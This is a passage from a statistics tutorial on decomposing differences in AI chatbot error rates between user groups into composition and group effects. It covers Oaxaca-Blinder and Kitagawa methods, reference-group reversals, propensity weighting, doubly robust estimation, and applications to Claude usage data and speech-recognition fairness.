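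The explained part values the difference in covariates at group A's coefficients, which makes A the reference group. The unexplained part is what remains because the two regressions differ. Adding and subtracting $\bar{x}_A^\top\beta_B$ instead makes B the reference group:

$$R_B - R_A = \underbrace{(\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A)^\top\beta_B}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_B-\alpha_A)+\bar{x}_A^\top(\beta_B-\beta_A)}_{\text{unexplained}}.$$

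In the running example, the only covariate is an indicator that is 1 for hard requests and 0 for easy ones. Group A's regression has an intercept of 5 points (its error rate on easy requests) and a coefficient of 25 (the extra errors on hard ones). Group B's has an intercept of 6 and a coefficient of 29. The average of the indicator is the share of hard requests, 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. With A as the reference, the explained part is 0.4 × 25 = 10.0 points and the unexplained part is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 points. With B as the reference, the explained part is 0.4 × 29 = 11.6 points and the unexplained part is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 points.

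These unexplained parts are standardised gaps from the previous section. The gap was 3.4 points at group B's mix and 1.8 at group A's. To see why they must agree, give the regression one indicator for every stratum and drop the intercept. The average of each indicator is then the stratum's share, $w_{gs}$, and least squares sets each coefficient to the average outcome in the stratum, which is the error rate $e_{gs}$. Substituting these into the formula with A as the reference gives

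$$R_B - R_A = \sum_s (w_{Bs}-w_{As})\,e_{As} + \sum_s w_{Bs}\,(e_{Bs}-e_{As}),$$

and the second sum is the standardised gap at group B's mix. It's easy to get the labels crossed here, because taking A's error rates as the reference means standardising to B's mix, and the reverse.

The methods therefore split the same 13.4 points as follows:

| Method | Composition (explained) | Group effect (unexplained) | Interaction |
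|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold, from A's side | 10.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Oaxaca-Blinder, A's rates as reference | 10.0 | 3.4 | – |
| Oaxaca-Blinder, B's rates as reference | 11.6 | 1.8 | – |
| Kitagawa, averaged | 10.8 | 2.6 | – |

The interaction falls in the unexplained part if A's rates are the reference, and in the explained part if B's rates are. Oaxaca and Sierminska prove that Kitagawa's formula is the Oaxaca-Blinder formula with the average of the two groups' coefficients as the reference, if the outcome is binary, every covariate is categorical and the regression is linear. An audit of error rates by stratum meets all three conditions.

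*The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca, 2009) derives standard errors for both parts, treating each group's average covariates as fixed. With group A as the reference, the 95% confidence interval for the explained part runs from 7.4 to 12.6 points, so the auditor can be confident that the mix of requests widens the gap. The unexplained part has the same interval as the standardised gap at group B's mix, −1.2 to 8.0 points.

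### Fitting a straight line instead of strata

The regression reproduces direct standardisation only when it has a separate indicator for every stratum. If the analyst instead enters task length as a number, the regression assumes that each extra hour adds the same number of points to the error rate. When that assumption is wrong, the decomposition can show a group effect where none exists.

Suppose a chatbot has the same error rate for both groups at every task length, but the rate rises steeply for long tasks. The last two columns show the error rates that a straight line fitted to each group would predict.

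| Task length | A: share | B: share | True error rate, both groups | A's fitted line | B's fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 10% | 5% | 3.4% | −4.6% |
| 2 hours | 30% | 30% | 8% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| 3 hours | 10% | 60% | 35% | 25.4% | 33.4% |

The overall error rates are 8.9% for group A and 23.9% for group B. The chatbot treats the two groups identically, so all 15 points of the gap come from the mix, and the standardised gap is zero at any standard mix. But the fitted regression line rises by 11 points an hour for group A and 19 for group B, because most of A's tasks lie on the flat part of the curve and most of B's on the steep part. Group B's tasks are one hour longer on average, so the regression explains 11 points and leaves 4 unexplained with A as the reference, but explains 19 and leaves −4 with B as the reference. The first result wrongly suggests that the chatbot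 is worse for group B, and the second that it is worse for group A.

Analysts can't detect the problem from the overall fit, because each line reproduces its own group's overall error rate exactly. The impossible prediction of −4.6% is a clue, but analysts seldom look at predictions for single strata. Three indicators, or a squared term for length, would solve the problem here.

A regression with one set of indicators for topic and another for length may not match direct standardisation, because it assumes that a given length adds the same number of points to the error rate whatever the topic. To guarantee a match, it needs an indicator for every combination of topic and length, which brings back the problem of sparse strata. Fitting a straight line for length avoids that problem because it estimates only an intercept and a slope for each group, however many lengths there are. But its estimate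 for an empty stratum depends entirely on the assumption that the relationship is linear.

### When the reference group reverses the conclusion

In the running example, the choice of reference changes the size of the group effect but not its direction. It can also change the direction, as the choice of standard mix can, if group B does better on some requests and worse on others. Suppose both mixes and group A's error rates stay the same, but group B's error rates are 3% on easy requests and 33% on hard ones. Group B's error rate is then 2 points lower than group A's on easy requests and 3 points higher on hard ones, and the crude gap is 11.0 points.

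| Reference rates | Standard mix | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | A's (80% easy) | 12.0 | −1.0 |
| Average of both | Pooled (60% easy) | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| A's | B's (40% easy) | 10.0 | +1.0 |

Depending on the case mix used, an auditor could report that the chatbot is worse for group A, worse for group B or equally good for both, and be arithmetically correct each time. A larger sample or a better regression would not remove the disagreement, because the figures are exact and the regression already fits every stratum perfectly.

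Economists have known since 1973 that the results of these decompositions depend on which group is the reference, and they call this the index number problem. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) investigates how often the choice of reference group reverses the sign of a result, and works out exactly when this happens for a linear regression.

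Switching which group's coefficients are used changes the sign of the explained part only if the difference in covariates raises the outcome under one group's coefficients and lowers it under the other's. With a single difficulty indicator, one group would need to have a lower error rate on hard requests than on easy ones, which is unlikely. The sign could change with a covariate such as prompt length, if extra detail reduced the chatbot's errors on one group's requests and increased them on the other's.

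The unexplained part can change sign only if the difference in intercepts and the difference in slopes have opposite signs. In the reversed example, group B's intercept (its error rate on easy requests) is 2 points lower than A's, but its slope (the extra errors on hard requests) is 5 points larger. The slope difference, multiplied by the share of hard requests, adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 point to B's error rate at A's mix and 0.6 × 5 = 3 points at B's. After subtracting the 2-point advantage, B's error rate is 1 point lower than A's if both groups have A's mix and 1 point higher if both have B's.

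Quintero and colleagues also prove that reversals occur for a large share of possible coefficients. They rescale every covariate so that its average is 0 in one group and 1 in the other. The explained part is then the sum of the reference group's slopes, so it changes sign when the reference group is switched if the two groups' sums have opposite signs. If every slope is equally likely to take any value in a range centred on zero, this happens exactly half the time. For the unexplained part, the share of reversals approaches one half as the number of covariates grows, and exceeds 40% with a modest number.

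As Quintero and colleagues acknowledge, real slopes are not drawn at random like this. Factors that raise the risk of death for men usually raise it for women too, and tasks that are hard for one group of users are usually hard for another. The proof is best read as showing that reversals are possible in ordinary conditions, not as predicting how often an auditor will meet them.

To see how often sign changes occur in practice, the team compared hospital deaths among men and women in 3,429 intensive-care patients. The covariates were age, type of unit and four measurements at admission, including heart rate and temperature. The team decomposed the gap in 139 subsets of the patients, such as those with a high temperature, using both reference groups and five kinds of model. The table counts subsets in which the explained or the unexplained part changed sign.

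| Model | Subsets with a reversal (of 139) | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| Boosted decision trees | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN, a pretrained transformer | 76 | 19 |

"Significant" is a fairly weak condition here because only one of the two conflicting estimates has to differ reliably from zero. Of the 139 subsets, 100 were random samples of the same patients, so they overlap heavily and the counts don't come from 139 separate tests. Many of the reversals probably involve parts close to zero, where small errors can change the sign.

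In one of the clearer cases, the death rate among 816 patients with a moderately raised heart rate was 3.5 points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference, the covariates explained 2.1 of those points, which was significant at the 1% level. With men as the reference, they explained −0.7 points, which was not significant. A doctor who saw only the first result might look for reasons why men arrive in worse condition, but the second result does not support the idea that they do.

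Sampling noise is less of a worry in the team's other dataset, a US census survey with about 870,000 full-time workers. The team compared incomes by race, sex and country of birth within states and industries. Linear regression produced reversals in 35 of 217 comparisons, 11 of them significant at the 5% level. For health insurance coverage, it produced reversals in 60 of 183 comparisons, 33 of them significant. Boosted trees produced 29 reversals for income, slightly fewer than linear regression. More flexible models therefore do not always make the problem worse, although the hospital data alone would suggest that they do.

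Quintero and colleagues advise analysts always to report the decomposition twice, once with each group as the reference. They doubt that the two versions answer different practical questions, at least in their hospital example. For a chatbot, the two versions arguably do, since each corresponds to a different standard case mix, which is another reason to report both.

### Averaged and pooled references

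A compromise between the two groups seems an obvious way out. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, show that the best-known proposals all belong to one family. Each uses a reference error rate in every stratum that is a weighted average of the groups' own rates,

$$r_s = \lambda_s e_{Bs} + (1-\lambda_s)\,e_{As},$$

with a weight $\lambda_s$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda_s$ to 0 or 1 everywhere makes A or B the reference. Reimers (1983) set it to one half, which with stratum indicators reproduces Kitagawa's split. Cotton (1988) used group B's share of all cases. Neumark (1988) in effect used B's share of the cases in each stratum, so that the reference is the error rate of both groups together.

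In the running example, Neumark's reference rates are 5.3% on easy requests and 33.75% on hard ones, which give an explained part of 11.4 points and an unexplained part of 2.0, compared with Kitagawa's 2.6. The unexplained part is smaller because hard requests come mostly from group B. This pulls the combined error rate on hard requests towards B's, so some of B's disadvantage is counted as an effect of request difficulty. Flachaire and Picard prove that Neumark's reference gives a smaller unexplained part than the other standard choices when the gap is the same in every stratum. This need not hold when the gap varies between strata, as it does here, and using B's own rates as the reference gives an unexplained part of 1.8 points.

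Neumark's reference has an advantage when the groups overlap little, because it never needs an error rate that nobody observed. In a stratum with cases from group B only, the reference is B's own rate. But the stratum then adds nothing to the unexplained part, so the method counts all of its errors as composition, although there is no evidence of what group A's error rate would have been there.

Quintero and colleagues object to compromises in general. An average of two explained parts can be small because both are small or because they are large with opposite signs, and the average doesn't show which. Kitagawa's split has the same weakness. In the reversed example, its group effect is zero, which looks like equal treatment, even though the chatbot treats the groups differently on both kinds of request.

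### Crediting the unexplained part to single covariates

Software for these methods often also lists how much each covariate contributes. This breakdown is reasonably safe for the explained part in a linear regression once the analyst has chosen a reference group, because each covariate's contribution is the difference in its average between the groups times its coefficient. It is less safe for the unexplained part, where it depends on which category the analyst leaves out of the regression as a baseline.

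The running example shows the problem with two categories. With A as the reference group, the unexplained part is 3.4 points:

- If easy requests are the baseline, the intercepts differ by 1 point and the difficulty indicator contributes 0.6 × (29 − 25) = 2.4 points.
- If hard requests are the baseline, the intercepts are the error rates on hard requests, which differ by 5 points. The indicator now marks easy requests, with coefficients of −25 and −29, and contributes 0.4 × (−29 + 25) = −1.6 points.

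In the same data, difficulty can therefore appear to increase or reduce the unexplained gap depending on the baseline, even though the baseline is only a coding choice. The total unexplained gap doesn't change, because the intercept makes up the difference.

Oaxaca's 2009 notes use real data to compare the salaries of male and female professors at US colleges and universities. Men's salaries were 26.6 log points higher than women's (a log point is 0.01 on the natural logarithm scale), so women earned roughly a quarter less. Measured characteristics explained 17.6 log points, and 9.0 remained unexplained. Degree type contributed −19.3 log points to the unexplained part when the baseline was "no advanced degree", but −1.1 when the baseline was a PhD. The intercept's contribution fell from 21.9 to 3.7, which offset the change. Degree type contributed 4.2 log points to the explained part with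 either baseline.

To avoid choosing a baseline category, analysts commonly make the coefficients of each set of categories add up to zero, an approach Oaxaca also describes. In the running example, this assigns 3.0 points to the intercept and 0.4 to difficulty. The result no longer depends on which category the analyst omits, but each category is now measured against the simple average across categories, and splitting hard requests into two categories would generally change that average. Numerical covariates have a similar problem with their zero point. Counting task length from one hour instead of zero moves points between length and the intercept.

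The gaps within strata do not depend on the baseline, so they are a better guide to where group B is worse off.

### What "unexplained" means

"Unexplained" means only that differences in the recorded covariates, valued at the reference coefficients, do not account for this part of the gap. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a 2026 study of ethnic and gender differences in the UK, attributes it partly to characteristics that have different effects in different groups and partly to factors that nobody recorded. Many readers take the unexplained part as a measure of discrimination because Oaxaca and Blinder were studying discrimination, but Oaxaca's own notes label it "discrimination" with a question mark.

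In a follow-up to the 1973 paper, Oaxaca noted that an entire earnings gap would be due to discrimination in the special case where men and women are perfect substitutes as workers. The matching condition for a chatbot is that requests in the same stratum are equally hard and equally well specified, whichever group sends them. Otherwise the 2.6 points may have nothing to do with how the chatbot treats group B. Flachaire and Picard do not interpret the unexplained part as a treatment effect, even though their formulas for it look just like those for the effect of a medical treatment, because nobody assigns group membership.

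Even when the unexplained part does reflect the model's behaviour, it does not show whether the model is unusually good for one group or unusually bad for the other. With Kitagawa's average rates as the benchmark, 0.9 of the 2.6 points arise because group A's error rates are below the benchmark and 1.7 because group B's are above it. Another benchmark would divide the 2.6 points differently. Labour economists face the same problem when separating favouritism towards men from discrimination against women, and they try to resolve it by asking what wages would be without discrimination. An AI auditor would need a comparable standard, such as a good human assistant's error rate on the same requests.

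The chatbot may still be at fault even when the explained part of the gap is large. Group B's users may send harder requests partly because the chatbot failed on their easier ones and the users rephrased those requests at length. The case mix would then partly reflect the chatbot's earlier errors.

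## Adjusting for many task covariates at once

Topic, length and language alone produced 200 strata in an earlier example, and each added covariate multiplies that number. Ten yes-or-no covariates make 1,024 strata, and twenty make more than a million.

Suppose each group sends 1,000 requests, spread evenly over all the strata. With ten yes-or-no covariates, about 62% of group B's requests fall in a stratum where group A has at least one request. The share falls to 3% with fifteen covariates and 0.1% with twenty. Real requests cluster in common combinations, so the overlap shrinks more slowly, but it can be poor even in very large datasets. Flachaire and Picard cite a study of 1.7 million Swiss employees by Strittmatter and Wunsch (2025), who compared women with men on the ten variables that best explain men's wages. In the private sector, 55% of the women had no comparable man.

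To get around this, analysts replace the table of strata with a model. They can model which group sends which cases, how errors depend on the covariates, or both.

### Weights from a classifier

Direct standardisation needs only a weight for each case, and a classifier can estimate the weights without any strata:

1. Pool the cases of both groups and set aside whether the model got them right.
2. Train a classifier to predict from the covariates which group each case came from.
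3. For each case, take the classifier's estimate of $p(x)$, the probability that a case with covariates $x$ came from group B.
4. Convert $p(x)$ into a weight for the chosen standard mix, using the table below.
5. Compute each group's weighted error rate, dividing by the sum of its weights.

| Standard mix | Weight of a case from A | Weight of a case from B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's own | 1 | $(1-p)/p$ |
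| Pooled | $1/(1-p)$ | $1/p$ |
| Group B's own | $p/(1-p)$ | 1 |

In the running example, group B sent 400 of the 1,200 easy requests and 600 of the 800 hard ones, so $p$ is 1/3 for an easy request and 3/4 for a hard one. At the pooled mix, group A's easy requests get a weight of 1.5 and its hard requests get a weight of 4. These are twice the weights of 0.75 and 2 that came from the stratum shares, and the factor of two cancels in step 5.

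Statisticians call $p(x)$ the propensity score. It can stand in for any number of covariates because, among cases with the same true score, the covariates have the same distribution in both groups. The classifier only estimates the score, so the analyst should check that the weighted groups match on measures such as average length and the share of each language.

If this classifier can nearly always predict which group a request came from, the groups have few comparable cases. Adding every available covariate can therefore do harm. Flachaire and Picard give the example of hair length in a study of pay. It predicts sex well but has no bearing on what anyone should earn, so including it only makes men and women look less comparable. Time zone would probably have the same effect in a comparison of chatbot users by country.

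### Regression on group and covariates

The other option is to model the errors. The simplest version puts both groups in one regression, with a separate intercept $\gamma_s$ for every stratum (a fixed effect) and a single coefficient $\delta$ for group membership:

$$y_i = \gamma_{s(i)} + \delta\, b_i + \text{residual},$$

where $b_i$ is 1 for group B's cases and 0 for group A's. Unlike the Oaxaca-Blinder method, which fits a regression to each group, this one assumes that the gap is the same in every stratum. If it isn't, least squares returns a weighted average of the stratum gaps:

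$$\delta = \frac{\sum_s v_s\,(e_{Bs}-e_{As})}{\sum_s v_s}, \qquad v_s = \frac{n_{As}\,n_{Bs}}{n_{As}+n_{Bs}}.$$

The weight $v_s$ is largest where both groups have many cases, because the gap can be estimated most precisely there. For easy requests it is 800 × 400 / 1,200 = 266.7, and for hard ones it is 200 × 600 / 800 = 150. Easy requests therefore get 64% of the total weight and hard ones 36%, so the coefficient is 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 5 = 2.44 points.

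So the coefficient is the gap standardised to a mix of 64% easy and 36% hard requests. An auditor who reports that "the gap is 2.4 points after controlling for difficulty" has chosen this mix without knowing it. The mix depends on the sample sizes, as the pooled mix does, but shifts in the opposite direction as they change. If group B sent 9,000 requests in the same proportions, the implied mix would move towards group A's and the coefficient would fall to 1.9 points.

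Here the coefficient lies between the gaps at the two groups' own mixes (1.8 and 3.4 points), but Flachaire and Picard show that it can fall outside that range. In their constructed example with four strata, the gap is 0.13 at one group's mix and 0.21 at the other's, but the group coefficient is 0.81 because most of the weight falls on a stratum with a large gap and good overlap. They advise against using this coefficient as the unexplained part unless the gap is known to be constant.

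With many covariates, the analyst replaces the full set of strata with a regression that gives each covariate its own effects. Ten topics, five lengths and four languages then need 17 coefficients instead of 200, but the analyst has to assume that the effects of topic, length and language are additive. The regression still implies a case mix, which is harder to work out than with the full set of strata.

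### Doubly robust estimators

A classifier can get the weights wrong and a regression can get the error rates wrong. Doubly robust estimators use both models, and give the right answer in large samples if either is correct. Flachaire and Picard derive them for a whole family of decompositions. With group A's error rates as the reference, which means standardising to group B's mix, the estimated gap is

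$$\frac{1}{n_B}\left[\sum_{i\in B}\big(y_i-\hat e_A(x_i)\big)-\sum_{i\in A}\frac{p(x_i)}{1-p(x_i)}\big(y_i-\hat e_A(x_i)\big)\right],$$

where $\hat e_A(x)$ is the error rate that a regression fitted to group A predicts for a case with covariates $x$. The first sum compares group B's actual errors with that prediction. The second measures how far the prediction misses on group A's own cases, reweighted to look like group B's, and takes the miss away.

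The earlier example of task length shows the correction at work. The chatbot had the same error rate for both groups at every length, but a straight line fitted to group A produced a false gap of 4 points. For group A's own tasks, the line is too low by 1.6 points at one hour, too high by 6.4 at two hours and too low by 9.6 at three. Group B's tasks are 10% one-hour, 30% two-hour and 60% three-hour tasks, so at its mix the average miss is

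$$0.1 \times 1.6 - 0.3 \times 6.4 + 0.6 \times 9.6 = 4.0 \text{ points}.$$

Subtracting it gives the correct gap of zero. If the classifier were also useless, and put the probability at 50% for every task, the correction would be zero because the line's misses average zero over group A's own mix, and the false gap of 4 points would remain.

Combining the models also makes flexible machine learning safer to use. Random forests and neural networks can fit steep curves, but their error shrinks slowly as data accumulate, and it carries over to a gap computed directly from their predictions. In a doubly robust estimate, the leading error is roughly the product of the two models' errors. If each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the product shrinks faster than sampling error, which shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, so ordinary confidence intervals remain valid. This also requires cross-fitting,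 which means fitting the models on one part of the data, computing the gap on another, rotating the parts and averaging the results. The whole procedure is called double machine learning.

Flachaire and Picard found that the formula has to match the reference. The one above uses a separate regression for one group. Formulas like it suit references with fixed weights, such as either group's own rates or the simple average of the two. Neumark's reference, which combines the groups' rates in proportion to their numbers in each stratum, needs a single regression fitted to both groups together. In 200 simulated datasets for each sample size, estimates from the mismatched formula still approached the truth, but too slowly. The confidence intervals narrowed around a slightly wrong value, so they became less reliable as the sample size grew.

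All three remedies adjust only for recorded covariates, and none can remove hidden differences between the groups' cases.

### The shared mix and a three-term decomposition

The 64/36 mix that the regression chose silently is one that an auditor might choose on purpose. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, built a decomposition around it. They wanted to explain why a model performs worse on new data than on the data it learned from, but the arithmetic is the same for two groups of users. They define a shared mix,

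$$w^\circ_s \propto \frac{w_{As}\,w_{Bs}}{w_{As}+w_{Bs}},$$

which is large where both groups have many cases and zero where either has none. For easy requests the expression is 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267 and for hard ones 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15, which scale to 64% and 36%. The crude gap is then a sum of three terms:

$$R_B-R_A=\sum_s (w^\circ_s-w_{As})\,e_{As}+\sum_s w^\circ_s\,(e_{Bs}-e_{As})+\sum_s (w_{Bs}-w^\circ_s)\,e_{Bs}.$$

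| Mix of requests | Error rates | Overall error rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's (80% easy) | A's | 10.0% | |
| Shared (64% easy) | A's | 14.0% | +4.0 points |
| Shared (64% easy) | B's | 16.44% | +2.44 points |
| Group B's (40% easy) | B's | 23.4% | +6.96 points |

The middle change is the group effect. The other two are composition effects and total 10.96 points, close to the 10.8 from Kitagawa's decomposition. Cai and colleagues caution against reading much into the split between the two composition effects, since one uses group A's error rates and the other uses group B's.

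A shared mix can also be defined by taking the smaller of the two groups' shares in each stratum, which gives two-thirds easy requests and a gap of 2.33 points. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions changed little between definitions. When the groups are of equal size, the classifier weight is $p$ for a case from A and $1-p$ for a case from B, so the cases that look most like the other group's count most. For unequal groups, Cai and colleagues add a correction that keeps the mix at 64/36 however many requests each group sends, whereas the mix implied by the regression coefficient changes with the groups' sizes.

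They tested the method on US census data from 2018. They used random forests to predict whether a person has a job and to tell the two populations apart. They created the differences between the training and target data, so they knew what result a correct decomposition should give. The table gives each term in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets.

| Training data and target data | Training mix to shared mix | Change in error rates at shared mix | Shared mix to target mix |
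|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, then Maryland, without education | 0.8 (0.7) | 6.3 (1.0) | 1.4 (0.7) |
| Only people up to 25, then everyone | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.4) | 17.2 (0.3) |
| Too many people up to 25, then everyone | 2.0 (0.8) | 0.3 (1.0) | 5.2 (0.6) |

In both age comparisons, the method correctly attributed the whole difference to composition. A naive comparison would have shown a 17-point gap even though people of the same age were equally predictable. This was a fairly easy test, since age was recorded and outweighed everything else. In the Maryland comparison, the team withheld education, which affects employment and differs between the states, so its effect appeared in the middle term, as if the two populations behaved differently. A new model that included education was right for 70% of people in Maryland, up from 61%.

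The covariates can also be features that a neural network has learned. This is appealing for chatbot requests because a list of numbers can summarise the whole text. Cai and colleagues tried this with two models that classify land use in satellite images. Both models were about 7 points less accurate on images from 2016 onwards than on images from before 2013. With the ordinary model's features, the decomposition assigned the whole loss to composition. The other model had been trained to find features that look alike in both periods, and with those features, the decomposition assigned 5.3 of the 7 points to the middle term. Training had removed differences between the images that still affected the errors, so an auditor should be wary when two groups look alike in a model's own features.

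### Overlap, extreme weights and effective sample size

Weights are unstable where one group is rare. If the classifier gives a request from group A a 99% probability of coming from B, the request's weight at the pooled mix is 100, so one error on it counts as much as a hundred errors on typical requests from A. A small mistake in that probability can change the weight a lot. At 99.5%, it would be 200.

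A standard summary of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$. This is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. In the running example at the pooled mix, group A's weights are 0.75 for 800 requests and 2 for 200. They add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,250 = 800. Reweighting costs the auditor the equivalent of 200 requests. At group B's mix, where the weights are 0.5 and 3, only 500 remain.

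The formula assumes that errors are equally variable across requests. The chatbot's errors vary more on hard requests, which have the large weights, so group A's exact standard error of 1.38 points corresponds to about 670 equally weighted requests.

Poor overlap makes the losses much greater. Suppose only 10 of group A's 1,000 requests were hard. At the pooled mix, each of those 10 would have a weight of about 30, and the effective sample size would be 102. At the shared mix, the effective sample size would be about 950, but only 3% of the mix would be hard requests, compared with 60% of group B's requests. The auditor would estimate the gap precisely on easy requests but learn almost nothing about the hard ones, on which group B's users mostly fail.

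Analysts often trim instead, dropping cases whose propensity score is too close to 0 or 1. Flachaire and Picard note that cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.05 are both common, that there is no agreed way to choose between them, and that the Swiss wage results changed with the cut-off. They also point out that an analyst who trims must either assume that no unexplained gap exists among the dropped cases or limit the comparison to a smaller population.

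### Cases that only one group brings

Weighting cannot compare the groups on requests that only one of them sent. If group A sent only easy requests, with an error rate of 5%, the crude gap would be 18.4 points. The shared mix would contain only easy requests, and the three terms would be 0, 1 and 17.4 points. The last term consists of group B's errors on requests that group A never sent, so it can't be read as a pure composition effect, although it looks like one. The chatbot might have failed group A on those requests just as often, or hardly ever.

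The auditor can still report that the chatbot fails on 35% of group B's hard requests, which is useful for improving the product. The auditor can also set limits on the unknown gap. Group A's error rate on hard requests must lie between 0 and 100%, so the gap at group B's mix lies between −38.6 and 21.4 points. If hard requests are at least as difficult for group A as easy ones, the upper limit falls to 18.4 points. These limits are wide because the data contain little information about the gap.

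A regression with stratum fixed effects gives zero weight to cases in strata that contain only one user group, so the group coefficient excludes these cases without warning.

### Experienced and new users of Claude

Anthropic's March 2026 report compares a chatbot's success between groups of users with fine adjustment for task, which is rare. It uses a sample of a million conversations from both Claude.ai and the API between 5 and 12 February 2026. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The outcome was whether Claude rated the conversation successful, so the comparison is subject to the problems of a model grading its own work.

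Taking experienced users as group A and newer ones as group B, the regressions gave the following gaps in failure rates:

| Held fixed | Gap (newer − experienced) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 5 points |
| Task | about 3 points |
| Task, model, use case and country | about 4 points |

Anthropic controlled for the task with fixed effects for clusters of similar requests and for tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. One cluster contains financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, so the regression compares experienced and newer users who made that kind of request. The difference in tasks appears to account for about two points of the five-point gap. That is less than one might expect, given how differently the groups use Claude. The clusters with the most experienced users include AI research and startup fundraising, while those with the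 newest include writing haikus and checking sports scores.

Clusters in which most conversations come from one group contribute little to the adjusted gap. A cluster with 90% of its conversations from one group gets only 36% as much weight per conversation as an evenly divided one. The 3-point gap therefore mostly reflects tasks that both groups commonly bring.

The gap grew again when Anthropic added more covariates. An adjustment widens a gap whenever the group that does better also has more of something that lowers success. Suppose that, within the same task, experienced users were 10 points more likely to make a kind of request that succeeds 10 points less often. Without adjusting for the kind of request, the analyst would underestimate their advantage by 1 point. Experienced users do use Claude more for work and write prompts that take more education to understand, so this kind of effect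 is plausible. Adding covariates also changes the mix that the regression implies, which can move the coefficient by itself. A change of one point between rounded estimates isn't strong evidence for either explanation.

Paying Claude users chose Opus, the most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. Knowing when to switch models may be part of what people learn with experience. If so, the model is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes part of the effect under study. Anthropic added controls for model, use case and country together, so the 4-point figure doesn't show how much the choice of model contributed. Its June report did isolate the model in a different comparison. Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in its chat products, on a five-point scale, and 0.26 points more among conversations that used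 the mid-range Sonnet model.

Anthropic suggests that people learn to get more out of Claude, and calls its results consistent with learning by doing, but they are also consistent with no learning at all. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 70%, and neither half improves. If the less successful half gives up within six months, the remaining users succeed 70% of the time and new users 65%, a 5-point gap. Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship bias, since its data exclude anyone who signed up a year ago and has stopped using Claude. It also acknowledges that early adopters may have been more technical from the start. Adjusting for task covariates cannot settle either question, because both are about the users rather than their requests.

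Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements in the same week, which brought in many first-time users and may have widened the gap. But it found similar results with other definitions of an experienced user, so the six-month cut-off is less likely to have produced the gap.

The task labels are another weak point, because Claude assigns them and nobody reads the underlying conversations. When Anthropic let three outside research groups query its analysis tool in 2026, it found that a poorly worded question could lead the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch. Mislabelling puts different tasks in the same stratum, so the adjustment leaves some of the composition effect in place.

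Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares users by skill instead of time since sign-up. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and compares only those that match on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of user. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, against 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. "Verified" means that Claude judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. But Claude also rated the user's expertise from the same transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look like a novice, and adjusting for the task would not remove that bias.

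### Many cases from the same user

Covariate adjustment does not account for the dependence between requests from the same user. If each user sends $m$ requests, and errors on two requests from the same user have correlation $\rho$, the variance of an average grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. If the requests in the running example came from 50 users in each group, with 20 requests each and a correlation of 0.1, this factor would be 2.9. The confidence interval for the standardised gap at the pooled mix would then widen from [−0.8, 6.0] to about [−3.2, 8.4] points.

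Clustered standard errors are a common alternative to resampling whole users. The analyst adds up each user's residuals before squaring them, so twenty related failures from one user aren't treated as independent. This changes only the margin of error, not the estimated gap. Anthropic clustered by user in the Claude Code study when it estimated how expertise relates to the amount of work Claude does per prompt. Those sessions came from about 235,000 people, who averaged fewer than two sessions each, so the correction may have been small.

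A random effect goes further and models the differences between users. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, developed this for automatic speech recognition. The usual measure in that field is the word error rate, which counts the words a system inserts, omits or gets wrong and divides by the number of words spoken. Inserted words can push the count above the number spoken, so the team treats errors as a Poisson count, which has no upper limit. For recording $j$ of speaker $i$, the expected number of errors $\lambda_{ij}$ follows

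$$\log\lambda_{ij}=\log N_{ij}+\mu_{g(i)}+r_i+x_{ij}^\top\theta,$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of words, $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the level for the speaker's group, $x_{ij}$ contains the covariates and $r_i$ is the speaker's own deviation. The model assumes that these deviations follow a normal distribution around zero. The group difference comes out as a ratio, $e^{\mu_B-\mu_A}$, which the model takes to be the same for every kind of recording.

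Simulations compared two groups of 5,000 recordings each, with no true difference between them. When each group's recordings came from 100 speakers who differed substantially, a test that ignored speakers found a significant difference 42.6% of the time, while the mixed model found one 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With 500 speakers, the rate for the test that ignored speakers fell to 14.9%. In a separate simulation of group composition, a feature that raised errors by 11% occurred in 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's. The unadjusted test wrongly found a group difference 83.3% of the time, and adding the feature to the regression reduced this to 5.1%.

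The team then compared men with women on LibriSpeech, a widely used speech dataset with an easier and a harder test set. Each figure is men's word error rate divided by women's, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Test set | Speakers | Ignoring speakers | With speaker effects | Also adjusting for the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 40 | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) |
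| Harder | 33 | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) | 1.19 (0.87–1.64) |

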